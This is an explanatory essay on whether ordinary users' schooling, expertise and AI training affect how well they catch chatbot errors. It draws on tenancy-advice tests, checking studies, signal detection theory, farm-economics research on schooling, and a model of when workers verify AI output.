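# Does the capacity to oversee AI outputs depend on a user's schooling and training?

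## What checking an AI's output involves, and what schooling might add

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied the same task for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to the job, trains them and gives them the power to intervene. In most everyday use, by contrast, a person puts a question to a chatbot (a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next), reads the answer and acts on it. Only that person can catch a mistake, and nobody has appointed or trained them to do so. Users differ widely in their schooling,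 their knowledge of the subject and their knowledge of AI, and any of these might affect how well they check.

### From the question to the correction

In *AI & tenancy advice*, Brendan Ross (2026) of the Tenants' Union of New South Wales describes testing the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on a typical case. He asked when a tenant had to leave after the landlord, who wanted to move back in, gave 41 days' notice by text message. All three answers were broadly right. Gemini came closest on the paperwork, but its answer included a false requirement that the landlord support the notice with a statutory declaration, a formal signed statement. None of the sources Gemini cited mentions one. A tenant who believed this might treat a valid notice as invalid and learn of the mistake at the tribunal.

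A tenant in this position first has to state the task. Ross's question left out the length of any current fixed term, which determines whether the correct notice period is 60 or 90 days. Gemini pointed out the omission, while ChatGPT and Copilot gave the impression that the period is always 90 days. Ross adds that the tenant and the chatbot may both fail to identify which other facts matter, so some knowledge of tenancy law helps even before the chatbot answers.

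Next, the user must decide whether to check. Most people say they check at least sometimes, but their behaviour is more divided. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly; 947 reported checking some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and logged the web pages they opened. The chatbot's answers were wrong half the time. On all six questions, 82 people consulted a source other than AI; 63 did so on none, though some of these questioned the chatbot further or tried another AI tool. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on who looked elsewhere, but people who reported more trust in chatbots consulted other sources less, which suggests that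 many participants were already inclined to check or not before the experiment began.

The tenant also has to notice that something is wrong, which is hard because a statutory declaration sounds like something a housing law would require. In a survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 11% of those who answered a question about checking said that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check this way miss the errors they cannot spot. Subject knowledge matters most for noticing errors. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students can readily check an invented reference or a wrong fact, but people without expertise in the field tend to miss flawed reasoning.

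Verification means testing the output against something independent of it, such as the legislation, an official page, a tenants' adviser or one's own calculation. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is not verification. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), which sorts students' descriptions of how they check AI answers, separates re-solving the problem from asking the AI to look again. Checking an independent source can still leave a person with the wrong answer. When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was wrong, people who opened more non-AI pages were no more likely to reach the right answer. The experimenters had picked questions on which web sources conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the mistake.

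Last, the tenant has to correct the answer and whatever rests on it. All three chatbots offered to help write back to the landlord, and Ross thinks mistakes start to compound at that point. Correcting a fault can take more judgement than finding it. In *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (2026), Rania Bouzekrai, a law student at the University of Sussex, describes a client who came to a housing clinic with nine legal grounds against her landlord, in a form that showed the influence of AI. The problems behind them were real, but only the claim about her deposit was still feasible, so someone had to know enough to drop the other eight.

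Oversight capacity is a person's ability to direct an AI, notice possible errors in its output, confirm or refute them, and correct the real ones. The decision to check is somewhat separate, because a person who can do all of this may skip checking when they are in a hurry or don't think the matter is worth the trouble. A low rate of checking is therefore weak evidence of low capacity.

### Four things that people call education

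Schooling is formal education, which researchers measure in years or by the highest level a person completed. Domain expertise is knowledge and practice in the field the AI's answer concerns. AI training is instruction in how AI systems work, how to prompt them and how to judge what they produce. General reasoning ability is the capacity to follow an argument, see a contradiction and work through an unfamiliar problem, whether or not schooling helped develop it. A tenants' adviser who left school at sixteen may immediately spot the false declaration that a physicist with a doctorate might miss.

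Reasoning ability, schooling, job expertise and AI training tend to be correlated in most populations. People who reason well often stay in school longer, schooling leads to jobs in which they build expertise, and employers in those jobs are more likely to pay for a course on AI. If graduates catch more errors than other users, any of the four could be responsible, and researchers who record only the degree cannot tell which.

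The four can also vary in opposite directions. In Yazan and colleagues' sample, older participants had somewhat more schooling (a correlation of 0.19) and somewhat less "chatbot literacy" (−0.20), measured as self-rated familiarity with seven AI-related items. Chatbot literacy did not predict who checked, but it did predict who reached the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. In a comparison by schooling alone, graduates would on average be older and less familiar with chatbots than people with fewer qualifications, which could hide a real benefit of schooling. The correlations are small, and Yazan and colleagues left both age and schooling out of their statistical models, so their experiment cannot show whether that happened.

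Familiarity with AI does not imply training in it, either. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), most respondents reported no formal or informal training in language technology or any other AI. Those people presumably learned what they know about chatbots by using them. Self-ratings are also a poor substitute for a test. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, cite a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, of which only three measured performance. They add that knowing chatbots invent things is different from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure. Their own test, a commercial product still in development, supplies every fact a task requires so that knowledge of the job is not mistaken for skill with AI, a precaution few studies of ordinary users take.

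### Bias, reliance and confidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. The user must have access to that evidence, so a tenant who had no means of checking Gemini's claim made a mistake but showed no bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which the user never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user looks and follows the machine anyway. A tenant who ignores Gemini's links shows the weak form. One who reads the linked pages, finds no mention of a declaration and still believes Gemini shows the strong form. Schooling might plausibly affect only one of these forms, since reading a source takes effort and skill, while believing it over a fluent machine takes some confidence in one's own reading.

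The bias also covers failures to act. ChatGPT and Copilot both left out the "tenant information statement" that the landlord has to provide. If a tenant has the official guidance but never looks for the statement because no chatbot mentioned it, psychologists call this an error of omission.

Over-reliance is a broader term that means accepting wrong AI output, whether or not there is contrary evidence. Researchers measure it by how often people follow wrong advice. Some use a stricter count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) includes only cases in which a person first answers correctly, then switches to the AI's wrong answer after seeing it. This shows that the AI changed the person's mind, whereas someone included in the looser count may already have held the same mistaken view. But the stricter count leaves out people who had no view of their own to begin with, which is probably usual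 when someone asks a chatbot about the law.

Calibration is how closely a user's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 80% sure of ten answers and gets eight right is well calibrated. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 95.4% of users were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's responses, but the survey did not test them, so it did not measure calibration. Yazan and colleagues did test their participants. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who were more confident in their final answer were right more often, but those who felt more familiar with the topic were right less often, so feeling familiar with a topic is evidently a poor indicator of domain expertise.

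### Why the detection rate needs a partner

A checker's detection rate, the share of wrong outputs they notice, is nearly worthless on its own, though it is the obvious measure of how well they check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and four users each decide which ones to reject.

| User | Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Answers judged correctly (of 100) |
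|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Suspicious | 8 | 45 | 80% | 50% | 53 |
| Discerning | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89 |

The user who rejects everything catches every error but gets no use from the chatbot. The suspicious and discerning users have the same detection rate and differ only in their false-alarm rate, the share of right answers they reject. The last column is also misleading, because it puts the user who accepts everything narrowly ahead of the discerning one. This happens because right answers are so common and because the column counts a missed error as no worse than a needless rejection.

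Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements made on uncertain evidence, deals with this by splitting performance into two parts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI: sensitivity is how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error on given evidence. Peh and colleagues use the standard formula for sensitivity:

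d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The discerning user scores about 2.1 and the suspicious one about 0.8. A user who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate scores zero, whatever that rate is.

How suspicious a user should be depends on how often the AI errs and on the stakes. In the table, right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, then under the formula from Peh and colleagues, the user should reject an answer only on evidence at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. If catching an error matters nine times as much as sparing a correct answer, evidence equally likely to come from either is enough. A tenant facing eviction therefore has reason to reject an answer more readily than someone settling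 a pub argument, even if the two are equally able.

Rejecting correct AI answers also does harm. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions in teams with AI, participants failed to take up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. If a study finds that educated users reject more wrong answers, they may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may only be more inclined to reject answers in general. Knowing how many right answers they rejected helps distinguish these explanations.

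### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Three questions need separate answers: whether educated users get better results with AI, whether they catch more of its errors, and whether more schooling or training would cause either.

A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps to separate results from error-catching. Let p be the chance that a person would be right alone and q the chance that the AI is right. Let r be how often the person takes correct advice when their own answer is wrong, and w how often they give up a correct answer for wrong advice. If the person and the AI err independently, then

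final accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − w) + (1 − p)qr

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and two users respond to its advice in the same way. Both switch to its answer 90% of the time when it is right and they are wrong (r), and 60% of the time when it is wrong and they are right (w). Alone, one user would be right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI, they reach 91.4% and 87.5%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to about four, and about 2.7 of those points come from questions on which the AI was right and the weaker user rejected its answer. Comparing only their finished work would show an education gap, the difference in average results between more and less educated people on the same task, but most of it would have nothing to do with catching errors.

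To measure how well people catch errors, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong and include correct ones alongside them. Such measurements are also the evidence that matters for distributed oversight, which relies on many ordinary users to notice and report AI errors.

It is even harder to establish whether schooling itself improves people's oversight of AI. Researchers can randomly assign people to an hour's course on AI, but not to twelve years of school. Comparing graduates with other users doesn't separate the effect of schooling from the other differences between them. Still, economists had reason to expect schooling itself to improve decisions long before chatbots existed, and much of their evidence came from farms.

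## Farmers and new seeds: the economic theory of schooling and decisions

A farmer decides which seed to plant, how much fertiliser to buy and whether to try a new method, and an economist can compare those decisions with the farm's costs and output. In the 1960s most economists who made such comparisons treated schooling as a measure of labour quality. In *Notes on the Role of Education in Production Functions and Growth Accounting*, Griliches (1970) built an index for American men that counted a worker as two average workers if his schooling group earned twice the average wage. By this measure, the quality of the workforce rose by about 0.8% a year between 1940 and 1967. But this kind of index doesn't separate workers' skill at doing a job from their ability to choose the right thing to do.

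### Doing the work and choosing the work

Welch (1970), in *Education in Production*, distinguished two effects of schooling. The worker effect is the extra output that a more educated person gets from the same inputs. The allocative effect is the gain from choosing inputs and products better, which depends on finding and making sense of information about prices and techniques.

Suppose a crop sells for 1 per unit, fertiliser costs 1 per unit, and x units of fertiliser produce 20√x units of crop. Profit is 20√x − x. The farmer should add fertiliser until the last unit brings in what it cost, which happens when 10/√x = 1, so the best x is 100 and profit is 100. A neighbour who tends the same field more skilfully and gets 5% more crop from the same 100 units earns 110, and the extra 10 is a worker effect.

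Now a new seed raises output to 30√x. The best x becomes 225, which gives a profit of 225. A farmer who plants the new seed but keeps using 100 units of fertiliser earns 200, so failing to adjust costs 25. A farmer who ignores the new seed still earns 100 and forgoes 125. Both losses are allocative, and skill in the field would not prevent either. Profit from the new seed equals 225 − (15 − √x)², so small misjudgements cost very little (using 196 units loses only 1). Using too much fertiliser can lose as much as using too little, since 400 units also earns 200. The farmer therefore needs to know roughly how much more fertiliser the new seed needs, as well as that it needs more.

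Rosenzweig (2021), in *BREAD IGC Lectures on Education*, puts the two effects into one formula. If S is schooling and π is profit, then

dπ/dS = (pθF′ − c)(dV/dS) + p(dθ/dS)F

Here p is the price of the crop, V the amount of the input and c its price. F is the output from the inputs, F′ the extra output from one more unit of V, and θ a productivity term that schooling may raise. The part with the bracket is the allocative effect, and the rest is the worker effect. At the best input level the bracket is zero, because the last unit brings in only what it costs. A farmer who has grown the same seed for decades has probably found that level by trial, so better judgement adds nothing. When the new seed arrives and the farmer is still using 100 units of fertiliser, one more unit brings in 1.5 and costs 1. Schooling that leads the farmer to use more fertiliser then raises profit, until the farmer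 reaches the new best level.

This distinction also affects measurement, because researchers who compare only farmers using identical inputs miss the allocative effect, which operates through the choice of inputs. Huffman (1999), in *Human Capital*, a review of education in agriculture, gives this as one reason why few early studies in poor countries found that schooling clearly raised output, along with low and uniform levels of schooling. Jamison, Lau and Lockheed (1979), in *Farmer Education and Farm Efficiency*, gathered 37 sets of farm data from low-income countries, and in six of them the estimated effect of education was negative. Huffman also describes a study of Nepal by Pudasaini in which the estimated effect of schooling depended on the outcome measured. The effect was 66% larger on value added, which reflects how well farmers choose their inputs, than on gross sales in a modernising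 region, but only 10% larger in an isolated hill region.

### Catching up with best practice

Before Welch, Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had modelled what schooling does when technology keeps improving. Let T be the best knowledge available, growing at a rate λ, and A the level of technology that people actually use. Practice catches up at a speed that depends on schooling, h, and on how far behind it is:

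dA/dt = Φ(h)(T − A)

A higher h means a higher Φ. In the long run practice grows at the same rate as knowledge, whatever the level of schooling. If Φ is high, A at first grows faster than T, but this narrows the gap and so slows A down until the two rates match. Setting the growth rate of A equal to λ gives the gap that remains:

(T − A)/A = λ/Φ(h)

| Growth of best knowledge (λ) | Catch-up rate (Φ) | Long-run gap | Practice as a share of best knowledge |
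|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 10% | 91% |
| 6% | 0.1 | 60% | 63% |
| 6% | 0.2 | 30% | 77% |

Doubling the catch-up rate raises the level of practice by about 9% when knowledge grows at 2% a year, and by 23% when it grows at 6%. If knowledge does not grow (λ = 0), everyone with any schooling eventually reaches best practice, and more schooling brings no lasting benefit.

The same equation also applies to a single improvement with no others after it. Two groups start equally far behind, and one catches up at a rate of 0.1 a year and the other at 0.2. The faster group's lead grows for about seven years, to a quarter of the initial distance, then shrinks to 12% of that distance after twenty years. The gap between more and less educated people can therefore widen at first after a new technology appears, even if it later closes.

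Nelson and Phelps assumed that Φ rises with schooling, citing evidence that better-educated American farmers had tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. They argued that these farmers could understand more of the technical information from seed companies, journals and the Department of Agriculture, and were better at telling promising ideas from unpromising ones. A farmer who understands less of the journals is prudent to wait until better-educated friends have tried the technique successfully.

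Theodore Schultz extended the argument from new technology to change of any kind in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974; journal version 1975). A disequilibrium exists when people could put their resources to better use at current prices but have not yet done so, like the farmer who plants the new seed with the old amount of fertiliser. Modernisation and growth keep creating such situations, and Schultz proposed that much of the economic value of schooling lies in helping people notice them and respond. On this view, schooling should be most valuable where circumstances keep changing. Huffman points out that experience is probably the better investment where they stay the same, because what a farmer learns from one season remains true in the next.

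### Fertiliser, cattle feed and ploughs in the United States

Huffman (1974), in *Decision Making*, tested the idea on Midwestern corn farmers. Between 1959 and 1964 the price of nitrogen fertiliser fell by 22 to 25% relative to the price of corn, and seed companies were selling new hybrids that responded well to heavier doses, so the best dose of nitrogen rose. Huffman estimated the best dose for each county and calculated how much of the necessary increase its farmers had made. If the best dose rose by 50 pounds an acre and farmers added 20, they had made 40% of the increase. Farmers adjusted faster in counties where they had more schooling. They also adjusted faster in counties with more agricultural extension (free advice from public experts) and in counties with larger corn acreages, where a better decision was worth more.

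Huffman also looked for a worker effect in corn. Schooling raised output per acre in the 1974 study but had no clear effect in a 1977 study of different counties. In both studies, counties with more schooling adjusted faster, but the data are county averages, so they cannot show that the more educated farmers within a county were the ones who adjusted.

Other American studies in Huffman's review compare individual farmers. Wozniak studied the use of two cattle-feeding technologies in Iowa in 1976: a feed additive introduced about a year earlier and growth-hormone implants, which had been available for several years. Farmers with more schooling were more likely to use the additive but no more likely to use the implants, as the theory predicts. However, Wozniak's later analysis of the same two technologies found that schooling raised the use of both, so the pattern is not completely reliable.

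The most relevant result for judgement concerns reduced tillage, which prepares a field without a traditional plough. It saves time and soil but is unprofitable on some land. Rahm and Huffman found that farmers with more schooling were no more likely to adopt it, but their decisions corresponded more closely to what a statistical model predicted from their soil, farm size and cropping system. Schooling seems to have improved their discernment without making them keener on new methods in general. A study that counted only adopters would have missed this effect. Similarly, the rate at which users detect AI errors cannot, on its own, show whether they are discerning or just suspicious.

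### New seeds in India

In the mid-1960s India began importing high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and corn, the start of the Green Revolution there. The new seeds were more sensitive to water and fertiliser than traditional ones and suited only some regions. Breeders kept releasing new varieties, so farmers faced new decisions every year about what to plant and how to grow it. For economists this was close to a natural experiment, because scientists abroad had developed the first seeds, and soil and climate determined which districts could benefit.

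Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig used a national survey that followed 4,118 rural households in 250 villages from 1968 to 1971, with another round in 1982. Households in which at least one adult had finished primary school were more likely to have tried the new seeds by 1971. Schooling beyond the primary level made little difference.

*Microeconomic Approaches to Development* (Rosenzweig, 2010) reports the main result. Before the new seeds arrived, farmers with primary schooling made about 10% more profit than unschooled farmers with similar assets. By the end of the eleven-year period, the difference had grown to 40% in states where technology had advanced a great deal, but had not changed in areas where the new seeds were of little or no use. Huffman cites a similar figure from the early years, a 39% advantage, but it compares households with primary schooling and fully irrigated fields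 to households with neither, so it overstates the effect of schooling.

None of these farmers could have learned about the new seeds at school. Rosenzweig infers that schooling had made them better at acquiring new knowledge. Schooling could have given them a head start, for instance because they could read the instructions, or it could have helped them learn more from each season's results. The difference affects how long their advantage should last. In the model Rosenzweig presents in the lectures, a farmer loses profit in proportion to their uncertainty about the right amount of an input. After N rounds of experience, that uncertainty is 1/(a + bN), where a measures what the farmer knew at the start and b measures how much they learn from each round. Suppose an unschooled farmer has a = 1 and b = 1, and that schooling doubles either a or b.

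| Rounds of experience | Schooled farmer's lead if schooling doubles a (head start) | Lead if schooling doubles b (faster learning) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A head start from schooling would help farmers most when they first plant the new seeds and would soon fade, whereas faster learning would give them an advantage that appears only with experience but lasts longer. The Indian data suggest faster learning. Among 450 farmers surveyed in two seasons, experience with the new seeds raised profits more for those with primary schooling, and their estimated head start was close to zero.

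### Ability, wealth, advisers and neighbours

A rival explanation for all these findings is that quick-witted children stay in school longer and also grow up to be better farmers. Foster and Rosenzweig followed the same farmers over time, which removes the effect of any constant advantage, such as good land or a talent that always adds the same amount to profit. But general reasoning ability might well become more valuable when new seeds arrive, and their method would not remove that effect.

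Research on wages offers some evidence that schooling has a causal effect. *Skills and human capital in the labor market* (Deming and Silliman, 2025) reviews studies that use differences in schooling unrelated to ability, such as those created by new compulsory-schooling laws or by admission cut-offs that some applicants barely pass and others barely miss. Most of these studies find that an extra year of education raises earnings by around 10%, close to what simple comparisons of more and less educated people show. The two methods do not always agree. For Indonesia, Rosenzweig contrasts a simple estimate of 9.4% with estimates of 3.6 to 7.45% from a school-building programme. Higher wages can also come from a worker effect, so these studies are stronger evidence that schooling has a causal effect than that it affects decisions.

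Family wealth could produce the same pattern. Nelson and Phelps conceded that some farmers were probably both educated and progressive because their families were prosperous and could pay for their education. Wealthier farmers can also better afford a failed experiment, and Indian households with more land adopted the new seeds more readily. Foster and Rosenzweig accounted for farm assets in their profit estimates, which weakens this objection but does not fully answer it, because farm assets do not measure a family's connections or outlook.

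Access to information can partly substitute for schooling, but schooling also works partly by leading farmers to seek information. In Huffman's corn study, farmers' own schooling mattered less to how fast they adjusted where they had good extension advice. But Wozniak found that educated farmers were more likely to talk to extension staff and attend demonstrations, so some of the apparent effect of advice may be due to schooling.

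Farmers also learn from one another. In India, profits from the new seeds rose faster where more people in the same village had already adopted them. Copying shrinks the education gap because less educated farmers benefit from a neighbour's judgement without having to reproduce it. Yang's study of small Chinese farms, which Huffman also reviews, found that the best predictor of a farm's value added was the schooling of its most educated household member, who often did no farm work. One educated household member seems to have been enough, at least where the farm was small and the decisions were simple.

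### What carries over to AI

Economists have recently revived the allocative effect under other names. Deming and Silliman argue that economists have too often treated workers as if firms assigned them to tasks the way they assign machines. In their account, ordinary cognitive skills make a person more productive at any task, while "higher-order" skills, including decision-making, govern which tasks a person takes on and whether to do them alone or with others. Someone using a chatbot makes a comparable decision when choosing which tasks to give it.

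Two economists apply the older theory to AI. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *How Can We Equip People to Ride the AI Wave*, starts from Schultz and argues that AI is creating disequilibria faster than any earlier technology, so the ability to adapt will be worth more than any particular skill. Hanushek (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to raise the earnings of more skilled people and lower those of less skilled people, because educated people are better able to adjust to change. Both make forecasts about the labour market, and neither tests whether educated people use AI better.

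Demombynes does offer evidence on adaptability. He uses data from 30 countries in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested "adaptive problem solving", the ability to reach a goal when circumstances are changing and no method is immediately at hand. Scores had a correlation of 0.81 with literacy and 0.84 with numeracy. Among adults with the same literacy and numeracy, average scores barely differed by level of education. Schooling may still improve adaptability, because schools teach reading and arithmetic, and holding those skills constant hides that contribution, much as holding fertiliser constant hides the allocative effect. Demombynes suspects that the basic skills make people more adaptable, but accepts that all three tests may partly reflect a general ability to do well on tests.

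Applied to AI tools, the theory predicts that schooling helps most while a tool is new and less as its use becomes routine. If schooling mainly speeds up learning, the gap between more and less educated users may widen at first. It may also take a long time to close, because AI developers, like India's plant breeders, keep releasing new versions. Evidence on the size of the gap comes from an experiment in Argentina that gave the same assistant to more and less educated adults, and evidence on the role of experience comes from usage records for Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

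The analogy is weakest on feedback. A farmer who uses too little fertiliser sees a poor harvest within months and can compare it with a neighbour's. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. If a tenant believes that the notice period is always 90 days and the landlord doesn't object, nothing corrects the belief. In the learning model, b is then close to zero, so ten or a hundred conversations leave the user little better at recognising a bad answer, and schooling cannot speed up learning from results the user never sees. Experience may even do harm if the user takes the absence of trouble as proof that the answers were right. Learning from neighbours is also harder because other people's conversations are private.

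A chatbot also differs from a seed in that it can explain in plain language what to do, much as an extension officer would. In the corn counties Huffman studied, good advice made schooling less important. AI could therefore narrow the education gap from the start, contrary to what the comparison with seeds suggests, as long as its advice is correct. Users need an independent way to find out when it is wrong.

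The farm studies measured profits and adjustment, which are results, and provide little evidence about error detection. A farmer learns of a mistake from the harvest without extra work, but a chatbot's user usually has to spend time checking for one, and must decide whether to check before knowing if there is a mistake to find.

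## A model of when a person checks the AI's work

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the output. The worker knows how often the AI errs and does whatever is personally best, weighing the benefits against the effort. Some workers accept everything the AI gives them, even though nobody in the basic model is gullible or biased.

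### The worker's two choices

The worker chooses d, the share of tasks to hand to the AI, and s, the effort to spend checking each answer. Effort ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (the most the worker can manage). A worker who finds an error discards the AI's answer and does the task from scratch.

Workers differ in two abilities. Checking ability, α, governs how likely a given amount of effort is to expose an error. Execution efficiency, β, governs how cheaply the worker can do the task unaided. A fast programmer who is poor at reviewing code has a high β and a low α. The detection function φ(s) gives the chance of noticing an error with effort s, and in the main example it is

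φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

A worker who makes no effort catches no errors, and each additional unit of effort catches fewer than the last because the worker finds the obvious errors first. At full effort, a worker with α = 0.5 catches half of the AI's errors and one with α = 1 catches two thirds.

Let a be the chance that the AI is right and m the chance that the worker is right when working alone. An answer can end up right because the worker did the task by hand and succeeded, because the AI was right, or because the AI was wrong and the worker noticed and then redid the task correctly. The success probability is therefore

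P = (1 − d)m + d[a + (1 − a)φ(s)m]

If doing the task by hand costs c, checking costs s and the AI costs nothing to run, the worker's expected cost is

cost = (1 − d)c + d[s + (1 − a)φ(s)c]

The worker gains b from a success and loses ℓ from a failure, so the worker's utility is

U = bP − ℓ(1 − P) − cost

Huang and colleagues set b at 8 and ℓ at 6, so succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 to the worker. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and working by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 5(1 − β). They chose these numbers to make the model's effects visible, so only the pattern of the results matters.

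### When checking pays

For a worker with β = 0.5, the effort of doing a task by hand reduces utility by 2.5. Working by hand gives a utility of 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0, while accepting the AI's answers unchecked gives 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1. The AI is less accurate, but the effort saved (2.5) outweighs the loss from extra failures (1.4), so this worker always delegates.

Whether to check as well depends on α. Catching an error is worth 8, because redoing the task brings a 75% chance of gaining 14 and costs 2.5. Errors occur in 35% of answers, and the first small amount of effort exposes them at a rate of 2α per unit. The return on that effort is 2α × 0.35 × 8 = 5.6α, and its cost is 1. Checking therefore pays only if α exceeds 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Above that threshold the best effort is √(1.4/α) − 1/(2α), which gives these results:

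| Checking ability (α) | Effort spent checking | AI errors caught | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 6% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% |

The last two workers put in nearly the same effort, so records of how long they spent checking would barely distinguish them. At the other end of the scale, a course that doubled a worker's α from 0.08 to 0.16 would have no observable effect, because checking isn't worthwhile at either value.

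For a more efficient worker, with β = 0.8, the effort of doing a task by hand subtracts only 1 from utility. That leaves 3.5, which is 0.4 more than unchecked delegation gives. This worker delegates only if checking can make up the difference, which happens once α reaches about 0.35. The worker then switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and checking it with an effort of 0.75, so two such colleagues with abilities of 0.34 and 0.36 would work in completely different ways. Final success falls from 75% to 74% at the switch, but the worker puts in less effort.

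The jump occurs because utility is linear in d, so the best share to delegate is always all or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with reliance on AI, workers near the boundary delegate only part of their tasks, so the change becomes gradual. Workers far from the boundary behave much as before.

### How a sensible worker can harm an employer

In the example, success rather than failure is worth 26 to the employer and 14 to the worker, and the employer bears only 0.3 of the worker's effort cost. If the earlier worker with β = 0.5 now has an α of 0.1, the worker's utility rises from 2.0 to 3.1 when the AI arrives, while the value of the work to the employer falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

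The employer would want this worker to check the AI's answers whenever α is above about 0.02, but checking isn't worthwhile for the worker when α is below 0.18. Between 0.18 and about 0.37, the worker checks, but so lightly that the employer is still worse off than before the AI was introduced. The employer gains only when α is above 0.37.

AI can also reverse an employer's ranking of two people. Suppose the employer requires a value of at least 6.4. A slow worker (β = 0.1) who checks fairly well (α = 0.5) scores 6.15 without the AI and 6.73 with it. The faster worker who checks badly falls from 6.75 to 4.9. Huang and colleagues call this verification amplification, because access to AI makes differences in checking ability matter more.

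All of this depends on the worker and the employer having different stakes. In this model, using a chatbot cannot leave people worse off if they use it for their own purposes, know how often it errs and bear all the consequences of a mistake, because they could always ignore it. A tenant asking about their own eviction nearly meets these conditions, but probably doesn't know how often the chatbot errs.

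### A more accurate AI gives less reason to check

For a worker with β = 0.5, the return on the first bit of checking is 16α(1 − a), so it is proportional to the AI's error rate. The table shows what happens as the AI improves and nothing else changes.

| AI accuracy | α above which checking pays | Errors caught at α = 0.5 | Errors caught at α = 1 | Final success at α = 0.5 | Final success at α = 1 |
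|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.18 | 40% | 58% | 76% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 21% | 44% | 83% | 87% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0% | 21% | 90% | 92% |
| 95% | 1.25 | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

In this example, α can't exceed 1, so nobody checks once the AI is 95% accurate. Results are better than with a less accurate AI, but every remaining error gets through. The two workers now get the same results, although one is still much better at checking. A study that gave people a very accurate AI might therefore find no education gap even if educated people were far better at spotting errors. Higher stakes would bring the difference back. The worker with α = 0.5 would check a 95%-accurate AI if success were worth over 30 more than failure, a little over twice the original figure.

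A better AI sometimes lowers the success rate itself. A worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 does everything by hand when the AI is 65% accurate, and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker delegates everything without checking, and success falls to 70%. The employer does not recover the loss until the AI is about 74% accurate.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with recruiters, found something similar. Some recruiters received AI recommendations about job candidates, and the quality of the AI varied at random. Those with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent longer on each résumé and were less likely to accept a recommendation automatically. These effects came from the more experienced recruiters, so experience evidently did not protect them. In the model, they may have resembled workers with a high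 β and a low α, who have the most to lose by giving up work they do well. But the recruiters with the worse AI also learned to work with it better over time, whereas the model of Huang and colleagues covers only a single task, with no learning.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is sensible if the AI is confident only when it is likely to be right. But if a chatbot words true and false statements in the same assured tone, its users can't tell from the tone when to check its work.

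### Paying people to stay alert

An employer could try to restore the incentive to check by paying for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what this costs and found that keeping a human supervisor vigilant becomes more expensive as an AI becomes more reliable, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, a supervisor who approves everything is almost always right and collects almost all of the pay.

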